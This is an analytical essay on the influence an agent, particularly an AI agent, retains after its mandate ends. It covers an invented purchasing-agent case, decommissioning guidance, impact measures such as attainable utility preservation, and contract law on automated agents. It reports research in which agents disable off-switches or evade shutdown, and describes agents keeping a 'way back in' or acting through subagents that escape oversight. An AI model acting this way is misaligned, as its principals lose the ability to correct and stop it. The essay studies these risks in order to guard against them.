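# Influence that remains after an agent hands back its accounts and funds

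## What an agent still has after it returns its keys and money

An agent is a person, organisation or AI system that acts for another person or organisation, called its principal. Examples include an estate agent selling a house and a program that buys stock for a shop. The principal gives the agent a mandate, which consists of a task, the powers to carry it out, and a term. When the mandate ends, the agent hands back its credentials, its accounts and any money it holds. This is called relinquishment.

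Relinquishment ends the agent's power to act in the principal's name, but much of what the agent did with that power stays in place. A purchasing manager who turns in her badge may leave behind contracts with years to run and suppliers who still call her personal phone. Leftover influence is the effect the agent still has on later decisions or options after relinquishment. A wind-down duty would require the agent to bring its activities and holdings to an orderly end when its mandate ends. How much such a duty could sensibly cover depends on what the leftover influence consists of.

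AI agents make the question more pressing. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that an AI agent, unlike a chatbot, deals directly with the outside world (a flight-booking site, for example) as well as with its user, and that, unlike ordinary software, it can work from underspecified instructions. An agent therefore leaves traces in other people's systems. Its principal never explicitly asked for some of these traces and may not know about them.

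Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, offer a notation that helps to locate those traces. They write a working agent as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness (the software that handles the model's memory, tools and credentials), E is the environment in which the agent acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. When the agent gives up its accounts and funds, H loses its credentials and U withdraws its authority. Most of the leftover influence is in E, which stays much as the agent left it. Zhu and Cai also ask whether an agent's objectives, memory, credentials and obligations survive from one episode to the next. Returning the passwords ends the agent's credentials but leaves open whether the other three survive.

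### An invented purchasing agent

The following case is an invention, with figures that keep the arithmetic easy. A firm gives an AI agent a 12-month mandate to buy its supplies. On the last day the agent returns 14 credentials and $310,000, and the accounts balance. It leaves behind:

- a 36-month supply contract at $20,000 a month, which it signed at the start of month 7;
- 25 contacts at suppliers, who write to the agent directly;
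- two subagents (agents that another agent creates or directs), which reorder stock every week;
- a warehousing company that it set up;
- forecasts of the firm's demand, which three suppliers hold;
- an ordering system that calls the agent's service at 40 points, so that at 40 places in the firm's software a step depends on the agent's answer.

Six months of the 36-month contract fell within the mandate and cost $120,000. The remaining 30 months will cost $600,000, nearly twice the cash the agent handed back. The agent may have done nothing wrong, since the long contract may have secured a good price and the firm presumably wanted its stock reordered. But an auditor who checked only the 14 credentials and the $310,000 would report that the agent had left nothing behind.

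### Why give an agent a term

A fixed term limits how much influence an agent can accumulate. The agent has less time to gather contracts, contacts and people who depend on it, and when the term ends, someone has to decide again whether the agent should continue.

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, made an early proposal of this kind for AI agents in a 2024 Atlantic article, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", and explained it in a podcast interview, Zittrain, Frazier and Patja's *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (2024). He worried about agents' momentum. Most services stop when the customer stops paying, so the need to keep paying is a natural checkpoint, and it also leaves a trail back to whoever is responsible. An AI agent can keep running without further payments if someone buys, say, ten years of computing in advance and walks away. In one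 of his examples, a person pays $500 to have a bot make somebody's life miserable wherever they turn up online, then forgets the grudge.

Zittrain based his proposed remedy on how the internet routes traffic. Each packet of data carries a "time to live", a count of the hops it may still make between routers. When the count runs out, the router drops the packet, so a misdirected packet cannot circle for ever. Similarly, Zittrain wanted an agent to stop after a certain number of steps until a human restarts it. Some kinds of agent might get more steps than others. The allowance would be visible from outside, so people could ask what an agent with a million steps was doing. He paired the limit with a sort of licence plate, a label through which others could reach the person or process behind an agent, and suggested a cap on liability to encourage people to adopt it.

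Zittrain offered this as a sketch, without specifying the number of steps or a body to enforce the limit. The analogy is also weaker here because a dropped packet leaves nothing to clean up, while an agent that stops after its last permitted step may leave a great deal. Zittrain's opening example suggests this problem. Robert Morris's 1988 worm spread from one Unix machine to the next, and the trouble came from its descendants, which Morris had not meant to release in such numbers. In the invented case, a step limit would stop the purchasing agent but leave both subagents reordering every week, unless the limit also passed down to them.

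Nor does the term shorten the contract. With six months of its own mandate left, the agent bound the firm for 36. A term therefore caps how long an agent can go on accumulating, and says nothing about how long the accumulated things last. It might even push slightly the wrong way, since an agent that wants its results to survive has more reason to prefer arrangements that outlast it once it knows the date of its departure. (That is a conjecture about incentives; no measurement stands behind it.)

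A known end date does give the firm an occasion to take stock of the agent's commitments, and a reason to keep a list of them from the start. Zittrain observed that new technologies seem to go from a stage when it is too early to tell to one when it is too late to do anything. He thought it far easier to mark AI systems as people put them in place than to hunt for them after something has gone wrong.

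### What retiring an AI agent means today

Retiring an AI agent is already a practical question for large companies. KPMG's survey for the second quarter of 2026 covered more than 200 senior leaders at US companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, and found that adoption of AI agents was 53%. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* reports this figure, then asks what happens when such a company wants to get rid of an agent.

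The most relevant official text is in a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and now under revision. In item Govern 1.7 of *AI RMF Core* (2023), NIST asks organisations to have procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely", without increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy. The item gives no further detail, but NIST's *Govern*, in the companion Playbook, lists what a retirement policy typically addresses: the concerns of users and communities, business continuity and financial risks, upstream and downstream systems, legal duties to retain data, possible future investigations, and migration to any replacement.

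Australia's rules for its own agencies are more concrete. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* covers retiring the entire production system, including the model. *Statement 40* requires an agency to define what it is shutting down and why, analyse the impact on its operations and stakeholders, and announce the retirement. *Statement 41* requires it to wipe servers and storage and terminate cloud services so that no data remains on them. The Digital Transformation Agency's later addendum on agentic AI, a second page titled *Decommission*, adds the secure shutdown of individual agents. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* describes the addendum as best-practice guidance.

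In practice, the work begins with credentials. Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket told IT Brew that each agent should have its own key to each outside service, so staff can tell which agent is running up charges and revoke that key alone. He also uses a broker program that grants access on demand, so the agent never holds the credential. Will Pocknell of Insight, a technology firm, pointed to a less visible leftover, a setting that lets one company's platform accept tokens from another's. Unless someone removes it, a path to wider privileges stays open after the agent is gone.

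Stopping the agent's jobs is a separate task, because a scheduled job can run even if no one remembers who scheduled it. NHI Management Group, a trade organisation concerned with the accounts that software uses, calls for documented evidence that the agent's endpoints (the addresses at which other programs call it), scheduled jobs and queues are all disabled. It warns that this tends to fail where no single register governs retirement and several teams hold indirect credentials or can replay old triggers. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* lists retired agents that keep running with live permissions as a common mistake. It recommends a script that automatically removes resources, revokes permissions, updates a register of agents and notifies dependent systems.

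Advice on archiving a retired agent conflicts. Guy Bourgault of the services company Concentrix advises firms to deactivate an agent without fully removing it, and to keep its prompts, guardrails and knowledge base so that they can bring it back quickly. Pocknell describes an offboarding after which it is almost "as if the agent never existed". NIST leans towards keeping data, and warns that indiscriminate deletion can increase risk because a regulator or a court may need the system later. Its list of data to preserve with a retired system includes usernames and passwords, which will still work if the organisation forgets to revoke them.

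The guidance covers the system and its infrastructure thoroughly, but has much less on how the system affected the world while it ran. NIST comes closest to covering these wider effects in two places. In *Manage*, it asks organisations to anticipate upstream and downstream consequences. Its list for generative AI, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GV-1.7-002*, includes users' "emotional entanglement" with the system. The guidance covers the invented case as follows.

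| What the purchasing agent left | Nearest item in the guidance | What the item leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with $600,000 to run | NIST's entry on continuity and financial risks | Whether an agent may sign beyond its own term |
| 25 supplier contacts | The Digital Transformation Agency's announcement of the retirement | Whom the contacts go on trusting |
| Two subagents | The Digital Transformation Agency's shutdown of individual agents | How the firm finds agents that its agent created |
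| Warehousing company | None | Who controls it now |
| Forecasts held by three suppliers | NIST's entry on data leakage after decommissioning | Information that the agent was free to share |
| 40 points in the ordering system | AWS's notice to dependent systems | How long the firm needs to manage without the agent |

The register that AWS recommends has the same gap. It includes fields for an agent's identity, owner, lifecycle stage, dependencies, capabilities and operating data, but none for contracts signed or companies founded.

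Bourgault recommends auditing an agent's last 60 days of activity before anyone switches it off. For the purchasing agent, that means roughly months 11 and 12. The audit would cover the subagents' weekly orders and one or two payments of $20,000, but not the signing of the contract, which happened about four months before the window opens. Sixty days is a reasonable span for learning who uses an agent, but too short for learning what the agent has committed its principal to.

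*Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists "rollbacks" among the infrastructure needed for agents. These are tools that help void or undo an agent's actions. But people must first decide which actions should be undone.

### A lasting effect, continuing steering, and a way back in

Much of what an agent leaves behind is simply the work. A town that hires a builder wants to have a bridge afterwards. The finished bridge will affect decisions for decades, including where people cross the river and perhaps where they open shops, so it counts as leftover influence under the definition above. But it is only a lasting effect. The bridge stays where it is even if traffic moves downstream, and the builder cannot open it, close it or charge a toll on it. Acknowledging that they built it will not get the builder a second contract on easier terms than anyone else.

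A subagent that is still running can carry a different kind of influence, continuing steering, in which something or someone still pursues the agent's aims or follows its directions. One of the purchasing agent's two subagents checks the stock each week and buys when the level drops below a target the purchasing agent set. If demand changes, the subagent adjusts its orders to keep hitting that target. A rough test for continuing steering is to vary the circumstances and see whether the response still serves the old aim. The test can be positive even if the purchasing agent is no longer running and never intended the result.

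Now suppose the firm's administrator has received and cancelled all 14 credentials, but would restore the agent's access if it sent her a single message. She follows no instructions from the agent and does nothing on its behalf, so the test for steering detects no influence. The agent still has a way back in, meaning leftover influence that would let it easily regain its former power. We can measure this influence by comparing how she would respond to the agent and to an unknown program making the same request. If she would refuse the unknown program but agree to the agent's request, the agent has kept some influence over her.

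The archive that Bourgault recommends also makes the agent easy to restore, but the firm decides when to open it, whereas the administrator responds to the agent. A firm may have excellent reasons to keep the archive and still want to know about the administrator.

A single holding can fall into more than one category, so classifying it requires looking at how it works, not just at its name in the inventory. A subagent that keeps live credentials and accepts messages from its creator is both a means of steering and a way back in. The 40 points in the ordering system look like a lasting effect, but they become a way back in once they begin to fail and somebody switches the agent on again to stop the errors. The supply contract is a lasting effect if its quantities are fixed, but it would be steering if the supplier took each month's quantity from the departed agent.

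A lasting effect is not usually a fault in itself, because principals appoint agents to change things. A town that hires a builder wants the bridge to remain after the job ends, and it can widen, close or demolish the bridge without asking the builder. Requiring the builder to remove it would defeat the purpose of the job without giving the town any more control. It is objectionable for an agent to keep steering events or to keep a way back in, because the agent then holds some of the principal's power after its claim to that power has expired.

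A lasting effect can constrain a principal far more than a little steering does. The firm could shut down both subagents in an afternoon if it knew about them, while the contract will cost it $600,000 whatever it does with the agent. The distinction between lasting effects and steering helps identify what the agent did wrong, but it doesn't measure harm. If the bridge is unsafe, the builder did bad work, and if the agent had no power to sign for 36 months, it exceeded its mandate. Both are faults on the day of the act, whether or not the agent ever leaves. The difficult case is a contract within the agent's powers whose length it chose to constrain the firm afterwards, because the agent might have chosen the same 36 months to get a discount, and the signed contract would read the same either way.

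## Measuring leftover influence against a baseline

Any statement about leftover influence is a comparison between the world the agent left and a baseline world in which it acted differently or not at all. The size of the influence depends on the baseline. The purchasing agent's contract counts as $600,000 of influence if the baseline has no contract, and much less if in the baseline another buyer signed a shorter one.

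Most of the exact work on baselines comes from research on side effects in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path, and its designers cannot list every object it should leave alone. Researchers therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the world. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of these attempts, conclude that such a penalty needs a default world to compare against, a measure of distance from it, and a model that predicts what an action will do. An auditor of a departed agent needs all three too, but can inspect the real world and mainly has to model the default one.

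### Four baselines

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats the baseline and the distance measure as separate choices and compares three baselines.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. But the world also changes without the agent. In one of the paper's test environments, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state cannot be restored. With two of the three distance measures tested, the penalty led the agent to take the dish off the belt. For the firm, this baseline would count a year of inflation and every resignation in the warehouse as the purchasing agent's influence.

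The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Inflation drops out, because prices would have risen anyway. But a firm whose buyer did nothing for 12 months would have empty shelves, so every box of supplies counts as the agent's influence. (An agent under this penalty may also gain by undoing its own good results, which is called offsetting.)

The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest step. Each effect counts once, at the moment the agent causes it. To include delayed effects, such as a vase breaking two steps after the agent puts it on a moving belt, Krakovna and colleagues run both worlds forward with the agent idle and compare what happens in each. This baseline is much more suitable for designers scoring an agent while it works than for an auditor on the last day. If the purchasing agent's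 latest step was to return its fourteenth credential, the contract exists in both worlds and isn't counted. The auditor would have to go back through the year and add up the differences at each step, and the contract would then show up in month 7. The 25 contacts might never show up clearly, since they probably grew out of hundreds of messages that each changed very little.

Both inaction baselines work badly where doing nothing is itself harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where a driver who does nothing crashes. Measured against a crash, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but warn that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Alexander Turner, whose own measure appears below, discussed the same difficulty on the podcast AXRP and proposed, at least for small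 environments, a default policy of keeping as many options open as possible. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that in the real world this policy would mean accumulating resources, which is very different from inaction, and Turner agreed that it would not work there.

A mandate reduces this difficulty because it defines the task. It also allows a fourth baseline, which is what a competent replacement with the same mandate would have left behind. Suppose an ordinary buyer, also in month 7, would have signed for 12 months at the same $20,000 a month. Six months, worth $120,000, would remain at the end of the mandate, so the purchasing agent's excess is $480,000. Suppose this buyer would also have rented warehouse space, written to suppliers from the firm's own address, shared the same forecasts, used a reordering rule in the firm's own software, and connected to the ordering system at 10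 points. The four baselines then count the following.

| State of affairs on the last day | Starting state | Agent never acted | Latest step skipped | Competent replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher market prices | Yes | No | No | No |
| Supplies bought during the year | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Contract with $600,000 to run | Yes | Yes | No | $480,000 of it |
| 25 contacts who write to the agent | Yes | Yes | No | The direct line to the agent |
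| Two subagents | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Warehousing company | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forecasts held by three suppliers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 40 points in the ordering system | Yes | Yes | No | 30 of them |

Only the baseline in the last column excludes the firm's ordinary business while keeping most of what an auditor would want to ask about. However, someone must decide what a competent buyer would have done, and two experienced buyers may disagree about whether a discount justifies a 36-month contract. For AI agents, the standard has to come from the mandate and from good practice in the trade, because a replacement that is another copy of the same model would probably have signed the same contract, making the difference zero however long the contract runs. Even then, if 36-month contracts become normal across the trade, this baseline will not flag them.

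The $120,000 that drops out of the comparison still binds the firm too. A firm that wants to list everything it must now manage should use the never-acted baseline and remove the obvious purchases. The replacement baseline is better for deciding how much of the list to count against the agent.

SABench, a test of AI agents introduced in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), also takes its baseline from the task. Each of its 201 office tasks, which involve email, calendars and support tickets, comes with an explicit list of the changes the user has authorised. The test subtracts these, along with a few bookkeeping entries, from the changes the agent actually made and counts the remainder as collateral damage. Across 2,211 runs with 11 models, collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, which an ordinary test would have marked as successes.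 Many of the cases in this second group came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before acting; without those tasks, the 12.8% figure falls to 4.1%. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%.

SABench is of limited use here because it records whether a change was authorised, not how much harm it did. If the firm's mandate allowed supply contracts but didn't specify their length, the 36-month contract would score zero on SABench, while the replacement baseline would still attribute $480,000 to the agent.

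### Relative reachability

After choosing a baseline, one still needs a way to measure distance from it. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. An agent that had broken one vase could no longer return, so breaking another 99 added nothing to its penalty. Krakovna and colleagues instead measured how many states had become harder to reach, and by how much.

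They define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the highest expected value of γ^N that any course of action can achieve. N is the number of steps the journey takes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Reachability is 1 if one is already there, shrinks with each extra step when γ is below 1, and is 0 if y can never come about. The distance between the current state s and the baseline state s′ is then

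d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y in the set S of all states, and |S| is the number of states in that set. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses count. A state that has become easier to reach does not make up for one that has become harder.

The contract shows what the discount does. Suppose each step is a month and γ is 0.9. Without the contract, the firm could switch suppliers in a month, so the reachability of that state is 0.9. With 30 months left on the contract and no way to buy itself out, reachability is 0.9^30, or about 0.04, so this state adds 0.86 to the sum. If γ is 1, the state adds nothing, because the firm can still reach it once the contract ends. An undiscounted measure therefore counts only irreversible effects and misses most of the commitments an agent leaves behind, which do expire but take a long time.

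The original experiments used small grids of squares. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good. Agents with the older all-or-nothing penalty took that path, while agents with the relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer one that left the box movable. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is impractical in anything much larger than such a grid, because it compares every state with every other. A firm has too many possible states to list. In a follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues used tasks instead of states, rewarding the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks.

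### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, had already replaced states with goals. Alongside the main task, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, and the agent pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here s is the current state, a is the action the agent is considering, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The sum runs over the auxiliary goals, numbered by i. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility for goal i, meaning the total reward the agent could expect on that goal if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. The vertical bars keep the size of each change and discard its direction. The agent then maximises

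R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

in which R is the reward for the main task. Scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the result does not depend on the units of the goals. The number λ, zero or greater, sets how heavily the penalty weighs.

Penalising an agent for becoming more able to do things can discourage it from evading shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the case of an agent that predicts its operators are about to switch it off. If it hides in the factory, it can achieve more on almost every goal than it could while switched off, and a penalty on losses alone would not count this against it. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose mandate is ending. A way back in is a gain in what the agent can do, so relative reachability, which counts only losses, would not penalise it.

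Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, usually with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), tabulates the results. The full method avoided the side effect in all five gridworlds. With the starting state as baseline, the agent disabled its off-switch and stopped a pallet it should have left alone. With the inaction baseline, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put the vase back. With a penalty on losses only, it disabled the off-switch. As few as five random goals were enough, which suggested that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Later work in the dissertation applied the method to larger environments built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. All of these environments are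 games whose rules the designer fully knows.

Other designs have since used the idea as a component. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several objectives for an agent that should accept correction. Each objective takes absolute priority over those below it, and the ordinary task comes last. One of the higher objectives limits the average change in a set of auxiliary utilities, calculated from the agent's beliefs about the world.

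### Whose options the measure counts

The formula uses the agent's own attainable utilities. When a robot breaks a vase, its penalty rises because the robot can no longer pursue goals that involve the vase, even though it is the owner who has lost a vase. On AXRP, Filan asked Turner why he had measured the robot's attainable utilities rather than people's. Turner said convenience was a big part of it, because a designer knows which actions a robot can take, whereas it is hard to quantify what a person can do. His more substantive reason was that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much people can have lost.

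That second reason stops applying when the mandate ends. The firm cannot redirect an agent that has left, so the agent's ability to put things right no longer helps the firm.

The two versions can give very different results, as an invented example shows. The agent-centred version uses three auxiliary goals for the departed purchasing agent. The agent's credentials have been cancelled, so it can do as little towards these goals as if it had never worked for the firm. Its attainable values are 2, 1 and 1 both in the baseline and now, so its penalty is 0. The other version uses three of the firm's goals: changing supplier, keeping production running, and cutting its spending. In the baseline the firm could attain 10, 8 and 6, but with the contract in force it can attain 7, 8 and 4. The total change is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5, about a fifth of the baseline total of 24. Relinquishment guarantees a good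 score on the agent-centred measure because that measure tracks exactly what the agent has given up.

Naiff and Goel call measures of the agent's own abilities "indexical". They add that an agent can get around a limit on its own power by creating a subagent, whose actions the measure doesn't count. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly criticizes attainable utility preservation and the future-task method for protecting the agent's options, and those of the people it affects only if they happen to coincide with the agent's.

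The agent-centred measure is still worth keeping. The administrator who would restore the agent's access after a single message raises the agent's attainable values well above the baseline, but may barely change the firm's until the agent comes back. The agent-centred measure is therefore better at finding a way back in, though the principal-centred one is better at finding contracts and dependence. A gain for the agent after its departure is suspicious, but a gain for the firm is what the firm paid for, so it makes sense to count only losses on the firm's side.

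Recent research has made progress on both sides. On the agent's side, *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA, a method for estimating empowerment, which is roughly how much knowing what the agent did improves predictions of a later state of the world. EELMA uses the text of an agent's interactions and doesn't require a list of goals. In puzzles simple enough to calculate true empowerment, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. In games, web browsing and tool use, agents with more empowerment tended to perform better at their tasks.

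A departed agent takes no actions, so its empowerment is zero, just as its penalty was. But Song and colleagues also found that actions with high empowerment often occur at pivotal moments in a run, and they suggest monitoring agents this way. Such a monitor might have flagged the signing in month 7, which an audit of the last 60 days would miss, though nobody has yet tried one on a year of purchasing. Krakovna and colleagues had noted another limitation, which is that empowerment may stay the same if an agent removes one option and supplies a different one. For example, a firm that has lost its old supplier and gained an unwanted warehouse might look no worse off.

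On the human side, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies a system that affects a person only through advice, and sets four conditions for a measure of power:

- it does not assume a probability distribution over goals, since the person has particular ones;
- it tracks the ability to make outcomes different, and gives no credit for good luck;
- it is exactly zero when the system's messages have no effect;
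- it yields a single number for the gap between what the person could have attained at the outset and what the actual course of events attains.

The third condition would be a sensible check on any count of the purchasing agent's contacts. Suppliers who ignore the agent's messages should not be included.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) goes further and gives an AI system the objective of increasing human power, understood as people's capability to attain a wide variety of goals. The analysis found that such a system might manage resources fairly and offer people a manageable number of options, but might also manipulate their beliefs or refuse to let them pause it if that increased total human power. This is a reason to have the auditor use a principal-centred measure rather than make it the agent's objective. An agent told to maximise its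 principal's options could conclude that the principal has more options if the agent stays. One remedy the paper mentions is to make the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or against human power, which gives it a reason to reduce people's dependence on it. A later paper using the same approach, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), leaves open how people affect one another's power, which is much of what happens between a firm and its suppliers.

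*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides a cruder measure for actual use. It grades conversations between people and AI systems by their potential to lead users into actions that do not express their own values. The lowest grade covers conversations in which the user keeps full control of decisions, or hands over only low-stakes or technical work. Because the grades describe what could go wrong within a conversation, an auditor cannot use them to measure the influence that remains after the system has gone.

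### Can a measure do without values?

Critics of impact measures object that no measure free of values can separate harmful influence from useful results. In an extreme example from Naiff and Goel, an AI system works out that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. If impact is the amount of matter displaced, killing every human is trivial by comparison. People don't consider it trivial, because they care about human lives and hardly at all about orbits a billion years from now. A measure has to include that preference to rank the two outcomes correctly.

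The objection also applies to the firm's score of 5. Three of those points are for a reduced ability to change supplier, and they count the same whether or not the firm got a discount in return.

Defenders of impact measures can accept this and still find the measures worthwhile, because a measure only has to be easier to specify than human values as a whole. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post that summarises the DeepMind research, makes the related point that it may be more feasible to keep an agent able to pursue the right goal than to guarantee that it learns that goal. The success with five random goals is some evidence for this, though only from gridworlds. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback which states deserve more weight. Turner and colleagues expect a small set of task-related goals to work better than random ones in more realistic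 settings.

Turner has become less hopeful about using such measures to contain very capable systems. On AXRP he compared the permitted impact to a knob, and predicted that competing firms would each turn it up a little further. That objection is to a limit on what an agent may do while it works. It is much less damaging to an audit after the mandate, which only has to tell the principal where to look. The firm can say, without a theory of human values, that it wants to be able to change supplier, replace its purchasing agent and stop buying altogether. It can then look at each fall in the score and decide whether it got something worthwhile in return. But it cannot find losses on goals it forgot to include. If nobody lists "choose where we store our stock", the warehousing company will score zero.

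## Contracts and commitments that outlast the mandate

The supply contract narrowed the firm's options more than anything else the purchasing agent left behind. Cancelling the agent's 14 credentials does not release the firm from the contract, because the firm is the legal buyer and the agent was never a party.

### Who owes the $600,000

American law has provided for contracts made by software for about 25 years. Under the *Automated Transactions* section of Minnesota Statutes, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The section comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, on condition that the agent's action is "legally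 attributable to the person to be bound".

UNCITRAL, the UN commission on international trade law, has since dealt with attribution in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). The two sides may agree on their own procedure for deciding who is responsible for an automated action. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. UNCITRAL's guide to the law describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Facts that can help identify the user include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The user does not have to know about the system's individual operations.

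By these tests the user of the purchasing agent is plainly the firm, which can therefore owe $600,000 under a contract that none of its staff has read. (The model law itself binds nobody until a country enacts it, although the UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a resolution on the text, passed without a vote.)

Under Article 8 of the model law, which countries can choose whether to adopt, the supplier could not rely on the agent's action if the firm showed that it could not reasonably have expected the action and that the supplier knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it. A supplier that offered a discount for a 36-month commitment, and got one, had little reason to suspect that the firm did not expect it. If the agent had signed for 360 months, at a cost of $7.2 million, the supplier would have a much harder time claiming that nothing looked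 odd.

Businesses can also settle the matter in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not adopted, offers several clauses for unexpected outcomes. Under one of them, a party can escape such an outcome only if it promptly notifies the other side. A firm that first reads its contract on the last day of the mandate, about six months after the agent signed it, is probably too late to give that notice.

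The firm can refuse further deliveries and pay damages. US law generally compensates a supplier for the bargain it lost, which may be less than the whole remaining price. If the supplier makes a 15% margin and cannot replace the lost sales, it loses about $90,000 on $600,000 of orders, plus any incidental costs. It may lose very little if it can sell the same goods to someone else at the same price and could not have served both customers. Leaving could therefore cost the firm far less than the $600,000 commitment, unless the contract itself sets a higher price for leaving.

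### Terms that keep steering the firm

A contract for fixed quantities ties up money but leaves the firm free to buy more from a competitor, change its products or reorganise its purchasing. A few extra clauses would let the agent's choices direct the firm's later decisions.

An exclusivity clause, for example, requires the firm to keep buying from the old supplier even if demand doubles and a competitor offers the extra goods at a lower price. The $600,000 doesn't include this cost, because it depends on purchases nobody had planned when the agent signed.

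Automatic renewal commits the firm to another term if it does nothing. Suppose the contract renews for 12 months unless the firm gives three months' notice. The first term runs through month 42, so the notice is due by the end of month 39, which is 27 months after the agent left. If the only reminder was in the agent's memory, the firm could easily miss the date and owe another $240,000.

An exit fee is harder to classify because it gives the firm more freedom than a contract with no exit, but also sets the terms on which the firm can leave. If the fee is F and n months remain, switching to a cheaper supplier saves money only when the monthly saving exceeds F/n. Suppose the contract costs $20,000 a month and the exit fee is fixed at $120,000. With 30 months left, a new supplier must be more than $4,000 a month cheaper, or 20%. With ten months left, it must be more than $12,000 cheaper, or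 60%. A fixed fee therefore makes switching less attractive as the contract runs down, even though the firm has less left to pay under it.

The supplier has its own commercial reasons to hold the firm to these clauses, even if it doesn't share the agent's aims. The clauses can therefore keep the firm on the agent's chosen course without further effort from the agent.

A clause that names the agent ties the contract to it more directly, even if the clause doesn't let the agent set the quantities. Such a clause can look harmless. In their draft, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner let the parties list the specific automated systems that may act under a contract. In one version, using an unlisted system is a breach. In another, the user still bears the legal effects of whatever the unlisted system does, and must also compensate the other side for its losses.

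A list like this can protect a supplier from dealing with software it knows nothing about. But if the purchasing agent is the only system on it, the firm cannot simply install a replacement. It can ask the supplier to amend the list, or give the work to people, since the draft permits automation without requiring it. It can also switch the old agent back on, which may well be the quickest solution but returns the agent to its role. Another version in the draft avoids this problem by having the parties describe the technical or functional requirements a system must meet, so that any replacement that meets them can take over.

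### Andon Market

People, rather than the agent, made the longest commitments at Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in working businesses, opened the shop in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna runs on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and selected the staff.

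Andon Labs signed the three-year lease. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson described the lease and permits as helping Luna a little with the initial setup, according to the local news site SFist. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish account that draws on The New York Times. That comes to $270,000 over 36 months, 2.7 times the budget Luna controlled.

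Andon Labs also formally employs everyone who works in the shop. The company has said that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, and added "For now" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs sort out the worker's pay, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report based on one by Bloomberg. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

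Luna did make smaller commitments. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's second week, Luna claims to have approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and consignment deals for art, without prior human approval. If Luna's own account is accurate, these are also Andon Labs' commitments under the rules on attribution.

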